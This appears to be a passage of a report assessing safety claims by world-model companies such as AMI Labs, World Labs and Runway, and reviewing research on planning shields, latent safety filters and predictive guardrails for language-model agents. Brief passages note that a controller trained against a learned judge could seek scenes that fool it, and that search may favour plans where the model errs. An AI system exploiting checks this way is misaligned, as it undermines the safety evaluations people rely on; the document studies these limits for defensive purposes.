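The statement is too strong even as a claim about goal-following. A planner minimises a predicted cost, and the prediction can be wrong. The best version of H-JEPA failed in 27% of its ant-maze tasks, so "attempt" would be more accurate than "accomplish". An agent with the built-in drives of LeCun's 2022 design, such as curiosity, would also do more than pursue the goals people give it. AMI may have dropped these drives, but its public statements don't make this clear.

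Goal-following also doesn't protect anyone from a user who sets a harmful goal, because a machine that can only accomplish its given goals will try to accomplish that one.

In an earlier TIME interview (*Yann LeCun*), LeCun separately proposed hard-wiring objectives so that a system "cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". A hard limit would come close to guaranteeing this, except where the world model fails to predict a violation. He also called the safety of superintelligent AI a complicated engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet has a good design for such a system.

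Yann LeCun likes to compare AI safety with aviation safety. In a note added to their interview with him, TIME's editors pointed out that the trial and error behind today's safe aircraft killed thousands of passengers. Aviation also became safer because investigators publish their findings after a crash, so other manufacturers and airlines can learn from it. For AI to become safe in the same way, its developers will have to disclose a good deal about what they tested and what went wrong.

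### What Fung and Rabbat have said

Pascale Fung gave the first invited talk at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, on 7 July. In Leiphone's edited Chinese translation, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, she says two kinds of agent need world models. One kind works through a wearable device such as smart glasses. It sees what the wearer sees and might explain, step by step, how to buy a ticket from an unfamiliar machine in the Paris metro. The other kind controls a car, drone or household robot and has to break a request such as "clean my room" into subtasks and then into small motor movements.

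Her safety argument is about hallucination, language models' tendency to make false statements that sound right. A false statement in a text may do little harm, because the reader can check or ignore it, but she said the same fault in a robot causes collisions. This is a good reason to want accurate predictions. But world models make false predictions too, as the *WARP-JEPA* results on Push-T suggest, and even an accurate model doesn't specify which outcomes the robot should avoid.

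Fung supported her case against language models with five benchmarks of physical understanding. On DeepPhy, which tests reasoning about mechanics and control, people scored 64.7%, Claude 41.2% and Gemini Pro 35.2%. On IntPhys 2, which tests physical intuitions (for example, that solid objects don't pass through each other), people were nearly perfect and generative models scored 55.6% at most. JEPA models did better than general-purpose models but worse than people. The DeepPhy comparison includes GPT-4o, from 2024, so newer language models may have narrowed the gap. The five benchmarks measure whether a system understands a scene, predicts what happens next or puts steps in the right order, and none of them requires it to obey a constraint.

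Her smart glasses also raise a problem for LeCun's statement about goals. She wants them to help before the wearer asks, by inferring from the scene whether someone at a coffee machine wants to make a cappuccino. This agent has to infer its goal because nobody has given it one, and if it infers the wrong goal, it will follow that goal as closely as it would the right one.

Michael Rabbat was less forthcoming. In September 2026, he took part in a panel on world models at the All In conference. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*, a second-hand account in Spanish, reports that AMI is still in a research phase and that Rabbat said the company would talk about its projects when it was ready. He added in a later email that AMI for now planned no public announcements about products or timelines. The company has begun work in manufacturing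 and biomedicine but hasn't said which will come first.

That is a reasonable position for a company with no product to sell yet. But Rabbat's email was about products and timelines, and AMI could publish a guardrail objective and test it on a simulated ant without revealing its products or timelines.

### The promise of openness

AMI's home page invites academic researchers to build the future of AI with the company "via open publications and open source". AMI has kept at least its promise of open publications. *H-JEPA* appeared a month after Rabbat's panel and includes the formulas, settings and failures that allowed this report to examine the model in detail. Leiphone also mentions an open dataset called Action 100M, and a workshop and competition on wearable AI.

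LeCun still strongly supports openness. In a post of 22 November 2026, he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get open models banned. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) sets this accusation beside Amodei's 2023 argument to the US Senate that developers can monitor how people use a closed model and withdraw their access, but can do neither once they have released a model openly.

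LeCun calls the guardrails immutable, but anyone with the code for an open-source planner can delete the guardrail term from its cost function. That would be easier than retraining a language model to ignore its safety training. But outside researchers could check an open guardrail for errors more easily than one a company keeps secret. AMI could get this benefit without much of the risk by publishing the guardrail and its test results before it releases any powerful model.

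### Looking for the safety work

AMI's public pages contain no safety policy, guardrail specification or safety evaluation, and mention no safety team. On 25 June 2026, the home page consisted of the aims and plans described above, the founders' names and links to pages for contact, hiring, press and updates. On 8 June, the updates page had one entry, the launch announcement from March.

The job advertisements are more informative because they describe the work AMI wants people to do. AMI Labs' *AI Scientist* lists the duties as learning from video, designing architectures that predict how the world changes, preparing data, planning efficiently and building evaluations for "understanding, prediction, and planning". The words "controllable and safe" appear only in the company description at the top.

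AMI Labs' *AMI Engineer* (2026) has the same description and a similar list of duties, but omits the evaluations. AMI Labs' *General Application* (2026) has no list of duties, so safety again appears only in the slogan. Built In's *AMI*, a page on a jobs site, summarises five vacancies, including one for research on 3D geometry and one for running the Montreal office. None of the summaries mentions safety.

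A person who wanted to build guardrails for world models would not have learned from these advertisements that AMI had such a job, but someone there may still be working on them. Persistent memory, the company's second aim, also appears only in the company description and not in the listed duties, which hardly suggests that AMI has given up on it. The company may have filled a safety post privately or advertised one elsewhere, and it may have added to its website since June.

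A news search finds no product, safety policy or guardrail test released by the company since *H-JEPA*. It does find another research paper, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online on 29 October. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they claim that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the claim holds up, it supports LeCun's case against very large language models, but it doesn't directly address whether a planner keeps to its limits.

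The first outside check on AMI's safety claims may come through Nabla. Smith reports that Nabla will get first access to AMI's world models and wants to use them in healthcare systems that the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, could certify. VentureBeat describes the aim as simulating complex, busy healthcare settings and reducing the mental load on staff. Nabla is not an independent judge of the technology, because LeBrun runs AMI and remains Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. The FDA would be independent and would want evidence that a medical device was safe for its stated use, but that evidence would cover only one product in one setting. A system that helps with hospital paperwork, for example, might never need a guardrail that keeps a robot's arm away from a patient.

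## World Labs, Runway, Odyssey and General Intuition

World Labs, Runway, Odyssey and General Intuition build world models, as AMI Labs does, but none of them grew out of LeCun's laboratories. "Guardrail objective" is LeCun's term, so it would be unfair to fault them for not publishing one. But they do promise control, and some offer tools for robots, so it matters what they mean by "control" and what they measure.

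### Generating video and controlling a system

LeCun distinguishes models that generate video from models that can be used to control a system. When OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, he objected on social media that realistic video doesn't show that a model understands the physical world. He argued that a clip has many plausible continuations and that a generator succeeds if it produces any one of them.

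If a robot arm pushes a mug towards the edge of a table, a video generator can show the mug stopping at the edge or falling off, and viewers would accept either clip. A planner has to predict which would follow from a push of a given strength, so that it can choose how hard to push. It doesn't need the reflections in the glaze, which the video generator has to draw convincingly.

In practice the two kinds of model overlap, because engineers can train a video generator further until it responds to actions, as Meta's researchers did with Nvidia's Cosmos.

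In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), co-founder Fei-Fei Li sorts world models by what they output. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at, and needn't explicitly represent three-dimensional structure. A simulator outputs a physically faithful state of the world that a program can compute with. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions. Li considers simulation the central function of the three.

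LeCun's design combines the last two functions, since a world model predicts states and a search uses those predictions to choose actions. "Control" in his design means the system's objectives determine what it does, whereas in a renderer it usually means a person decides what the picture shows.

### World Labs

World Labs opened Marble, its first widely available model, to the public in November 2025. *Marble* (2025) describes a model that turns several kinds of input into a full 3D world. The model stores scenes as large collections of Gaussian splats, which are small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs that a computer can draw quickly from any angle.

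Its successor, Atlas, went to selected partners on 1 September 2026 and was released more widely on 12 November, with creative tools and a developer interface. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model works with text, images, camera positions and depth maps (images that record how far away each point is). It generates one image or depth map at a time. Each starts as noise, which the model removes in steps before adding the result to the context for the next one. Every image in that context has a position in 3D space, which helps the model keep a scene consistent when the camera returns to it.

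World Labs promises "pixel-perfect camera control" in the announcement. A user draws a path for the camera, and Atlas produces up to a minute of video along it. Moving the camera changes only the view, whereas a robot's movement can change the scene itself. World Labs doesn't list robot commands among the inputs, so Atlas on its own can't compare two ways of picking up a mug.

A demonstration called Frameboy, released a week before the wider launch, lets people walk around an Atlas world in a web browser. IT之家's *李飞飞 World Labs 团队发布“游戏掌机”Frameboy* describes an on-screen games console with a direction pad for moving and a stick for looking around. Frameboy runs at up to 15 frames a second on powerful cloud hardware, and the reviewer found it slightly jerky.

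World Labs reports two measurements of Atlas. In the first, outside raters judged which of two models had better followed an intended camera path. They preferred Atlas to five recent video models, by margins from 75% (against MiniMax H3) to 94% (against Seedance 2.5). But Atlas received the exact path as numbers, while the other models received a description in words because they don't accept camera positions. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of them. The test shows that precise input gives precise camera work, but it can't separate the model's quality from the advantage of the input format.

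The second measurement is more relevant to robots. Given several photographs of a scene and the positions of the cameras, a model must predict where each visible point lies in space. The error is the distance between the predicted and true points relative to how far away the point is:

relative error = | predicted point − true point | / | true point |

Atlas's average error over seven datasets was 0.0253, compared with 0.0287 for the best of five specialised models. World Labs ran all five itself. An error of 0.0253 is about 10 cm for an object 4 metres away. On one dataset, a specialised model did better than Atlas, with an error of 0.0402 against 0.0424. Atlas's largest error, 0.060, was on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car. For a pedestrian 20 metres away, that is 1.2 metres, which could be enough to place them on the pavement when they are in the road.

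Atlas also invents whatever the photographs don't show. In one demonstration, it received a single ground-level photograph of a garden and drew the view from the air. The garden was right and everything around it was imaginary. A second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and a third corrected the main house. A film-maker wants the gaps filled in, but someone testing a delivery robot in the scene needs to know whether there is really a flat path behind the cottage or a flight of steps. World Labs doesn't describe any output that marks the invented parts.

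It does want robot makers to use these scenes. In one demonstration, its staff filmed two large spaces with a phone, reconstructed each from 24 frames, and generated the colour and depth images that different robots would see while moving through them. For tasks that involve handling objects, Atlas "aids in building" a simulation in which the objects move and interact. The announcement gives no figures for how well a robot trained or tested this way performs in the real world.

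World Labs expanded this work in July 2026 by acquiring SceniX, a robotics simulation company. SceniX turns one physical task into many simulated variations, in which developers can train a robot's controller, or policy, and test changes to it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) says this helps teams find failures earlier and spend less on hardware experiments.

Ekonomist's *Çip savaşlarında yeni perde*, a Turkish news report that relays CNBC, quotes Li as saying that robots and vehicles become much safer when they can learn in digital worlds that respect physics before anyone deploys them. This is reasonable, because a robot can spill hot tea in a simulation without scalding anyone. But practice reduces spills only if the training treats a spill as bad, so Li's approach also needs someone to specify the harm, though in the training rather than in a planning cost.

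World Labs has published nothing to suggest that it works on such specifications. Its *Research & Insights* lists 21 posts and news items from May 2024 to November 2026, on subjects such as 3D generation, streaming, funding and robot simulation. None of the titles or summaries mentions safety or constraints. These are company posts, which usually contain less about failures than research papers do.

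The chip maker AMD now owns World Labs. It announced the $8.2 billion purchase on 28 September 2026, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) confirms that AMD completed the purchase and paid entirely in shares. It cites a report by the financial site AI Stock Wire, based on AMD's regulatory filing, that the deal closed on 13 November. AMD issued 14,978,322 new shares, worth about $8.0 billion at that day's price. The careers link on World Labs' home page now leads to AMD's careers site.

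Li became AMD's chief scientist. AMD, which owns World Labs, wants to learn how the most advanced models use computing power so that it can plan future chips. It therefore has the money and a reason to fund larger models at World Labs, but no obvious reason to fund guardrails.

### Runway

Runway became known for its video tools for film-makers and now sells several products based on what it calls a general world model, GWM-1. According to *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Runway built each version by further training its video generator, Gen-4.5, on specialised data. The models generate video frame by frame, so they can respond to new input while the video is running.

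"Control" has at least two meanings across these products. In GWM Worlds, the user is in control. They describe an agent, a setting and its physics, for example a drone over mountains, and then steer through the scene with text commands. The model works properly if it follows those commands, even if the user flies the simulated drone into a crowd.

GWM Robotics predicts how a scene will change from a robot's point of view. Videomaker's *Runway announces its AI general world model GWM-1* describes it as a learned simulator where developers can test a robot's controller before risking the hardware. A separate program controls the robot, and the world model only shows the consequences.

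Runway also makes robot controllers. Runway's *Policy Model* describes training GWM-1 on a customer's own demonstrations so that it predicts actions from cameras and other sensors. A newer model, Praxis-1, which Runway calls a "world action model", takes camera images, the robot's current state and a task, and predicts the actions that will carry out the task. It is free to download and adapt, including for commercial use. Runway argues that a model that has learned how objects behave from large amounts of video has a head start in controlling a new type of robot.

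In LeCun's terms, Praxis-1 belongs with models that control a system, but it doesn't work the way he proposes. Runway describes a model that goes from observations to actions, without searching over alternative plans or using a cost function to score them. This is closer to Mode 1 in LeCun's 2022 design, the fast policy that acts without using the cost module. Praxis-1 therefore has no cost function where a designer could add a guardrail term. To keep the robot's arm away from a child, a designer would have to include that behavior in the training data or put a separate check between the model and the motors.

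A separate check may be the better option, since a few lines of ordinary code can stop a robot arm when a sensor detects a person nearby, whatever the model predicts. Because the weights are open, customers decide whether to install the check.

### Odyssey and General Intuition

Odyssey generates video that responds to the user while it plays, and its Odyssey-2 Pro model is available to developers. eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment* lists possible uses for the model and for World Labs' developer interface, such as generated operating rooms for medical students and simulated disasters for emergency crews. These uses are meant to make people safer, but they depend on accuracy. A student who practises on a generated patient that bleeds unrealistically may be worse off than one who didn't practise.

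The company's main published result for its next model, Odyssey-3, concerns physics. The original Physics-IQ test gives a model the start of a filmed event, such as one object striking another, and compares the video it generates with what really happened. The comparison covers where, when and how much things move. Odyssey-3 scored 66.1 on a version called Physics-IQ Verified and averaged 63.37 over four runs.

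Generated video differs from run to run, so an average over four runs and a headline score are different quantities. The gap of 2.73 points between them therefore doesn't show progress or an error in either number. A fair comparison with another company's model would need the same version of the test, number of runs and method of combining them.

Physics-IQ, like the benchmarks Fung cited for AMI Labs, contains no agent that has to obey a constraint, so neither figure measures whether a system obeys one.

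General Intuition grew out of Medal, an app on which players share clips of their video games. It worked with Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, to make MIRA, a world model trained on games.

Games are useful for training action-conditioned models because software can record the button and stick inputs that cause each movement alongside the picture. Most internet video has no record of the commands behind what it shows, which is why Meta's researchers also needed robot recordings. "Control" in these models ordinarily means that the generated scene responds correctly to the player's input.

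Whether this carries over to robots is an open question. Games are an unusual source of data about harm because players face no real consequences and drive into each other on purpose. A predictor can still learn from these crashes what follows a collision. But a policy that imitates players would learn their habits as well as their skill, so General Intuition or its customers would have to correct those habits before using the policy in a real vehicle.

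### The claim to succeed language models

Runway comes closest to LeCun's view of language models. In its introduction to GWM-1, Runway argues that language models "alone won't solve the world's hardest problems", such as robotics, disease and scientific discovery. By saying "alone", Runway leaves language models a role, but it also wants models that learn from their mistakes as people do, with most of the trial and error in simulation.

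World Labs also presents world models as the next frontier of AI. Li credits language models with an extraordinary command of concepts and reasoning, but she argues that the physical world has a different structure, which a model has to learn from space and time. Her argument supports adding a new kind of model more than replacing language models. Atlas reuses much of the design of language models. It is a transformer that generates its output in sequence, and World Labs lists this as an advantage because it can adopt the techniques that make language models fast.

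Odyssey calls its developer release a "GPT-2 moment", which suggests that world models are where language models were in 2019, shortly before they became widely useful. None of these statements amounts to LeCun's claim that scaling language models cannot lead to human-level AI. General Intuition's work with games is compatible with that claim being true or false.

### World models as test environments

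These companies' work is most useful for safety when someone uses a world model to test a robot's controller. The world model is then separate from the controller and doesn't select the robot's actions.

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Stanford, New York University and Google DeepMind, tests robot controllers in a world model that generates video in response to a robot's actions. Each test starts with a real photograph from a robot's camera. The controller chooses an action based on the photograph, the world model generates what the camera would see next, and the controller chooses again. A second AI model, which can interpret images, then classifies the resulting video as a success or a failure. Repeating this many times gives an estimated success rate, and the estimates correlated strongly with success rates on real robots.

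Runway did something similar. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot controllers inside GWM-Robotics and compared the outcomes with real trials. The correlation was 0.95. With only eight controllers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.99 if this is a Pearson correlation. Even a correlation of 0.74 would make the simulation useful for choosing which controllers to test on hardware.

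Correlation shows whether the simulation ranks controllers correctly, but not whether its success rates are accurate. Suppose three controllers succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real trials and in 50%, 30% and 10% of simulated ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every simulated score is 30 points too low. This error doesn't affect the choice of the best controller, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether a robot hits a person once in a thousand trips or once in a million.

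Both studies also measure task success. The same method could count violations, because the judge could check for spilled tea as easily as for a delivered mug. The judge's mistakes would make the count less reliable, much as a learned guardrail's mistakes make it less reliable. The advantage over a guardrail is that the controller isn't searching for scenes that fool the judge, unless its developers also train it against that judge.

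Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving software, applies its GAIA models, which generate driving video, directly to safety. GAIA-2, from 2025, produces matching views from several cameras around a car, and engineers can specify the car's movements, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout. This lets them create situations too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a vehicle cutting in at the last moment. With GAIA-3, introduced in December 2025, they can regenerate a recorded drive with the car on a different path and the rest of the scene unchanged.

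Wayve's work involves measuring both the generated video and the driving software. For GAIA-2, Wayve measured how realistic the images and motion were, and whether the generated vehicles appeared where the engineers had asked for them. These figures show whether the generated scenes are a fair test. Engineers can run the driving software through a scene to see whether it brakes, swerves or hits something.

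Testing driving software in GAIA is safety work that needs no guardrail objective. GAIA has no term that penalises a crash, and adding one would make it less useful, because a test environment has to be able to show crashes. Any penalty belongs in the training or the rules of the driving software. The test lets engineers find a situation in which the software fails before it happens on the road. They then have to repair the software, because the test can't intervene during driving.

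A generated test can miss failures. If other road users keep to their recorded paths when the car's path changes, the scene can't show whether the driver behind would have braked in time. If a company trains and tests its software in scenes from the same model, the tests can also miss faults that the model's errors caused in training. For example, if the generated pedestrians always step back from the kerb when a car approaches, the software learns that it needn't slow down, and it passes the tests because the pedestrians step back there too. Only drives on real roads, or tests in a simulator with different errors, would reveal the problem.

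## Research that does add safety constraints to these models

Several research groups have built constraints that, unlike tests in a generated world, act while the robot is planning or moving.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) is the main example. It describes a planner for parking simulated vehicles that uses LeWM, a small world model LeCun helped develop. LeWM's own planner, like H-JEPA's, scores a plan only by how close it gets to a goal or subgoal, so it cannot represent a safety constraint.

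### From latent states to metres

A latent state doesn't directly give the distance between a car and a wall. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues leave LeWM frozen and train two more networks on top of it.

The first network, a motion predictor, takes the latent states that LeWM predicts for a proposed series of steering and speed commands and estimates what the vehicle's position and heading would be at each moment. It learns this from recordings that include the vehicle's true position. The second network, a decoder, marks the areas of the current camera image that the vehicle must not enter. Its training penalises a missed obstacle more heavily than a false alarm.

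The planner then checks its limits in metres and degrees. LeWM is frozen, so its latent states don't change their meaning, which was the problem Byrnes raised.

The decoder can mark where obstacles are now, but not where they will be in three seconds, because of how LeWM makes predictions. The decoder reads a grid of numbers that the encoder produces for separate patches of the image, but LeWM predicts only a single summary of each future image. The planner therefore treats obstacles as stationary, which is reasonable for parked cars but not for pedestrians.

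### A margin set from past errors

The predicted path will always be slightly wrong, and near a wall a slight error matters. The researchers set a safety margin by conformal calibration, a statistical method based on the model's past errors. They took 1,000 recorded drives that they had kept out of training and compared the predicted path with the real one. Each drive received one score:

score = the largest value of (error / σ), at any moment and in any coordinate

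Here σ is the largest error in the training data for that coordinate at that point in the prediction. Dividing by σ puts centimetres and degrees on a common scale and allows for errors that grow with time.

The researchers then sorted the 1,000 scores, took the 951st smallest and called it q. The margin around any new prediction is q × σ. If q were 0.6 and σ were 50 cm for the sideways position four seconds ahead, the planner would allow for the vehicle being up to 30 cm to either side of its predicted position.

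If a new drive comes from the same source as the 1,000 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 951/1,001 chance, or just over 95%, of falling within the margin. Each score is the largest error in a whole drive, so the 95% applies to the entire path at once.

Such a margin addresses the earlier case where a wrong prediction made a dangerous plan look acceptable, as long as the calibration data included errors of that size.

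### Planning with the brakes in reserve

One planning cycle works as follows.

1. The encoder processes the last three camera images, and the decoder marks the unsafe areas in the newest one.
2. The planner draws between 160 and 640 candidate series of commands, depending on the task, each covering about five or six seconds.
3. LeWM and the motion predictor work out the path for each candidate, and the program adds the margin.
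4. The shield goes through each candidate step by step and checks whether the vehicle could still brake to a halt without its widened path crossing a limit. At the first step that fails, it replaces the rest of the candidate with braking.
5. The planner averages the resulting candidates, giving more weight to the cheaper ones, and draws new candidates around the average. It does this six or seven times.
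6. The final average goes through the shield once more, because the average of a path to the left of a pillar and a path to the right may run straight into it.
7. The vehicle carries out the first fifth of a second of the plan, and the cycle starts again.

This is a hard limit rather than a weighted term. If even immediate braking fails the check at the start of a cycle, the program reports failure and returns no plan.

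### The parking results

The three tests involve a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real 12-space car park. Each test has 96 scenarios. The vehicle starts roughly 7 to 12 metres from its space and must stop within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of the target. A run is unsafe if the vehicle hits something, leaves the permitted area or, with the trailer, jackknifes.

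| Planner | Car, success | Trailer, success | Reconstructed car park, success | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM with a safety penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% | 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% | 34.4% with the trailer |
| JEPA-Shield without the margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% | Some in the first two tests |
| JEPA-Shield, complete | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% | None |

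No violations in 288 runs means that the true rate on scenarios like these is probably below about 1%.

The first row comes closest to testing the weighted guardrail in LeCun's slides. A network estimates the vehicle's clearance along the predicted path, and the planner adds a large penalty to the cost when the estimate is negative. The car still broke a limit in more than a third of its runs. This is only one network with one penalty weight, and the trailer figure is somewhat unfair because a trailer can jackknife far from any obstacle. Still, the result agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which a penalty works only as well as the prediction it is applied to.

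Removing only the shield from the complete system gives a cleaner comparison. In the trailer test, 34.4% of runs without the shield were unsafe and 5.2% failed harmlessly. With the shield, no runs were unsafe and 17.7% failed harmlessly. The net effect was that nearly two thirds of the unsafe runs became successes and the rest became harmless failures.

LeWM's original planner, which steers towards a picture of the goal, never parked successfully in the first two tests and had a 1% success rate in the third. In a separate test, it reached almost every goal about a metre away but at most 21% of goals 4 metres away. So most of JEPA-Shield's success comes from planning in physical coordinates.

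### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the test results might suggest. It covers errors in the predicted motion but not errors by the decoder, so if the decoder misses a bollard, the 95% guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also holds only at time steps a fifth of a second apart, and the vehicle travels 30 cm between them at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second.

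The guarantee applies to a single plan carried out to the end, but in the tests the vehicle replanned after every step. One successful trailer manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds and about 127 plans. If each plan has up to a 5% chance of failing, the guarantee gives no useful limit on the chance of failure over the whole manoeuvre. The test results were much better than the guarantee alone would suggest, because leaving the margin causes a crash only when an obstacle is close by.

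The most important assumption is that new plans resemble the calibration drives. Those drives followed recorded commands from experts and controllers, but the planner chooses high-scoring plans from thousands of candidates. As *WARP-JEPA* suggested, a search may favour plans for which the model is unusually wrong. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover every candidate at once, and that the selected plan must also satisfy the assumption.

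### Safety filters in latent space

JEPA-Shield depends on limits that someone can draw on a map. A spill is harder to define by distances, though anyone can recognise one in a photograph. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore keep the constraint in latent space. They train a classifier ℓ that gives a latent state z a negative score if it shows a failure. They then train a second network to estimate

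V(z) = min( ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach )

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is negative if the failure has already happened or if no action can now prevent it. In one simulated example, two blocks fell over at step 28, and V had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The filter checks each action that a person or program proposes. If the predicted next state scores too low, the filter substitutes the action that best avoids failure. V fills part of the critic's role in LeCun's 2022 design because it predicts harm beyond the planning horizon.

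In the simulated test, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Its developers had already trained it with a penalty for toppling, but it still toppled them in 18 of 50 runs (36%). With the filter, this fell to 10 runs (20%), a drop that could just about be due to chance, and safe successes rose from 64% to 80%. In another test, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. A deliberately bad controller often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it spilled less than 5% in all but one of the runs that had a spill.

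The filter ran 15 times a second, fast enough to override a person steering the arm. But Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed V would assure safety only relative to the training data. That data included 150 demonstrations of spilling, and nobody will collect a similar set for injuries such as scalding a child.

Two of the same researchers later tested what happens when a camera can't detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera never failed.

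A second task was to avoid pouring rice from an opaque bottle. The camera-only model estimated a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. When the model also used a touch sensor, it made this mistake only once.

In the wax task, a simple classifier on the ordinary camera's latent states was still right 87% of the time, but most moments were safe, so it could reach that accuracy without detecting overheating reliably. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy reduced the problem by using the extra sensors during training and calibrating the controller to intervene earlier. Both changes made the robot safer but more cautious.

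### Margins in latent space

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLS², a method that combines a latent classifier with conformal margins and uses a modified LeWM as its world model. SLS² calibrates one margin for the model's prediction errors and another for the classifier's mistakes, then searches for a plan that stays safe for every error within those margins. It also requires the predicted states to remain in a region that contains most of the calibration data. LeCun's 2023 slides list avoiding bad plans where the model is uncertain as an unsolved problem, and SLS² is a working approach to it.

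In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. In another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives results from about 35 trials per task. The planner without margins had two versions, and the table includes the simpler one.

| Planner | Cube, reached goal | Cube, kept limit | Rope, reached goal | Rope, kept limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
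| No constraint | 83% | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| Latent safety filter | 89% | 0% | 100% | 37% |
| Constraint without margins | 92% | 25% | 92% | 78% |
| SLS² | 97% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

The unconstrained planner reached the goal with the cube 83% of the time and broke the limit every time. Most of the planning papers publish only success rates, which would not have shown these violations.

The latent safety filter did badly here, though it worked perfectly in a third task, which limited the angle of a robot's joint. Nath and colleagues set up the filter themselves, and its developers might have got better results. SLS² also ran on real robot arms with a rope, but only without constraints. The SLS² guarantee again assumes that errors during use resemble those in the calibration data.

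### An ordinary shield beside a JEPA

A robot could also rely on conventional code to enforce its limits and use the world model only to choose among the plans that the code allows. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, test this on simulated manipulation tasks. Their shield, the code that enforces the limits, contains no learned parts. It checks a map of the surroundings, the robot's joint limits and speeds, and whether the robot could still stop in time. A JEPA predicts how likely each plan is to make progress or cause a collision, but it can't approve a plan that the shield has rejected.

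Each version of the robot ran for 600 episodes. Without protection, it collided in 18% of them. The shield alone reduced this to 4%, the JEPA alone to 9%, and the two together to 3%. The success rate rose from 55% with the shield alone to 62% with both. So the shield, which is conventional code, provided nearly all of the protection, and the JEPA mainly helped the robot finish its tasks. Zhong and colleagues write that the JEPA "contributes no guarantee whatsoever".

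The shield takes 14 milliseconds on the robot's computer, compared with 590 for a full decision involving the JEPA. Keeping the two separate therefore has a practical benefit, because the robot can brake before the world model has finished predicting. But the shield checks only the hazards in its own model, and the paper says it could miss, for example, a transparent obstacle or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

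The paper reports that the JEPA missed 14% of collisions at a threshold chosen to catch 90%. This statistic deserves little weight because every method should miss roughly 10% at such a threshold, yet the random baseline missed 88%.

### Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Some developers of language-model agents also use predictions as guardrails. Before an agent publishes a file or turns on a stove, another language model predicts the consequences and checks them against safety rules. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this helps.

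The experiments compare agents that receive no predictions, agents that can request a prediction as advice, and agents whose actions a predictor can veto. The agents worked on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. The office scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The household column gives the share of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Office safety: none / advice / veto | Office completion: none / veto | Household safe success: none / veto |
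|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that relying more on predictions does not steadily improve safety. Advice lowered the office safety score for two of the four agents, and the veto increased safe household successes for only one. The veto also reduced office task completion for three agents, by as much as 8.4 points, and used about six times as many tokens on office tasks. But it raised the office safety score for all four agents, so vetoes did better than the paper's title suggests.

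Differences of a few points may also be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe success in the household tasks fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when advice was available, even though it never requested any.

The predictions were often unreliable. The researchers tested seven predictors on recorded tasks, up to six actions ahead. Many had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions, and several got much worse beyond the first action. Overall accuracy can be high simply because risky actions are rare. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

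Zhao and colleagues also tampered with the predictions for three of the agents. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the office safety score by 3.5 points and cut completion by 10.5. This shows that the agent didn't need the explanations to stay within the rules, though the veto still protected it using the original risk judgement. When the researchers reversed the judgements as well, safety rose to 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

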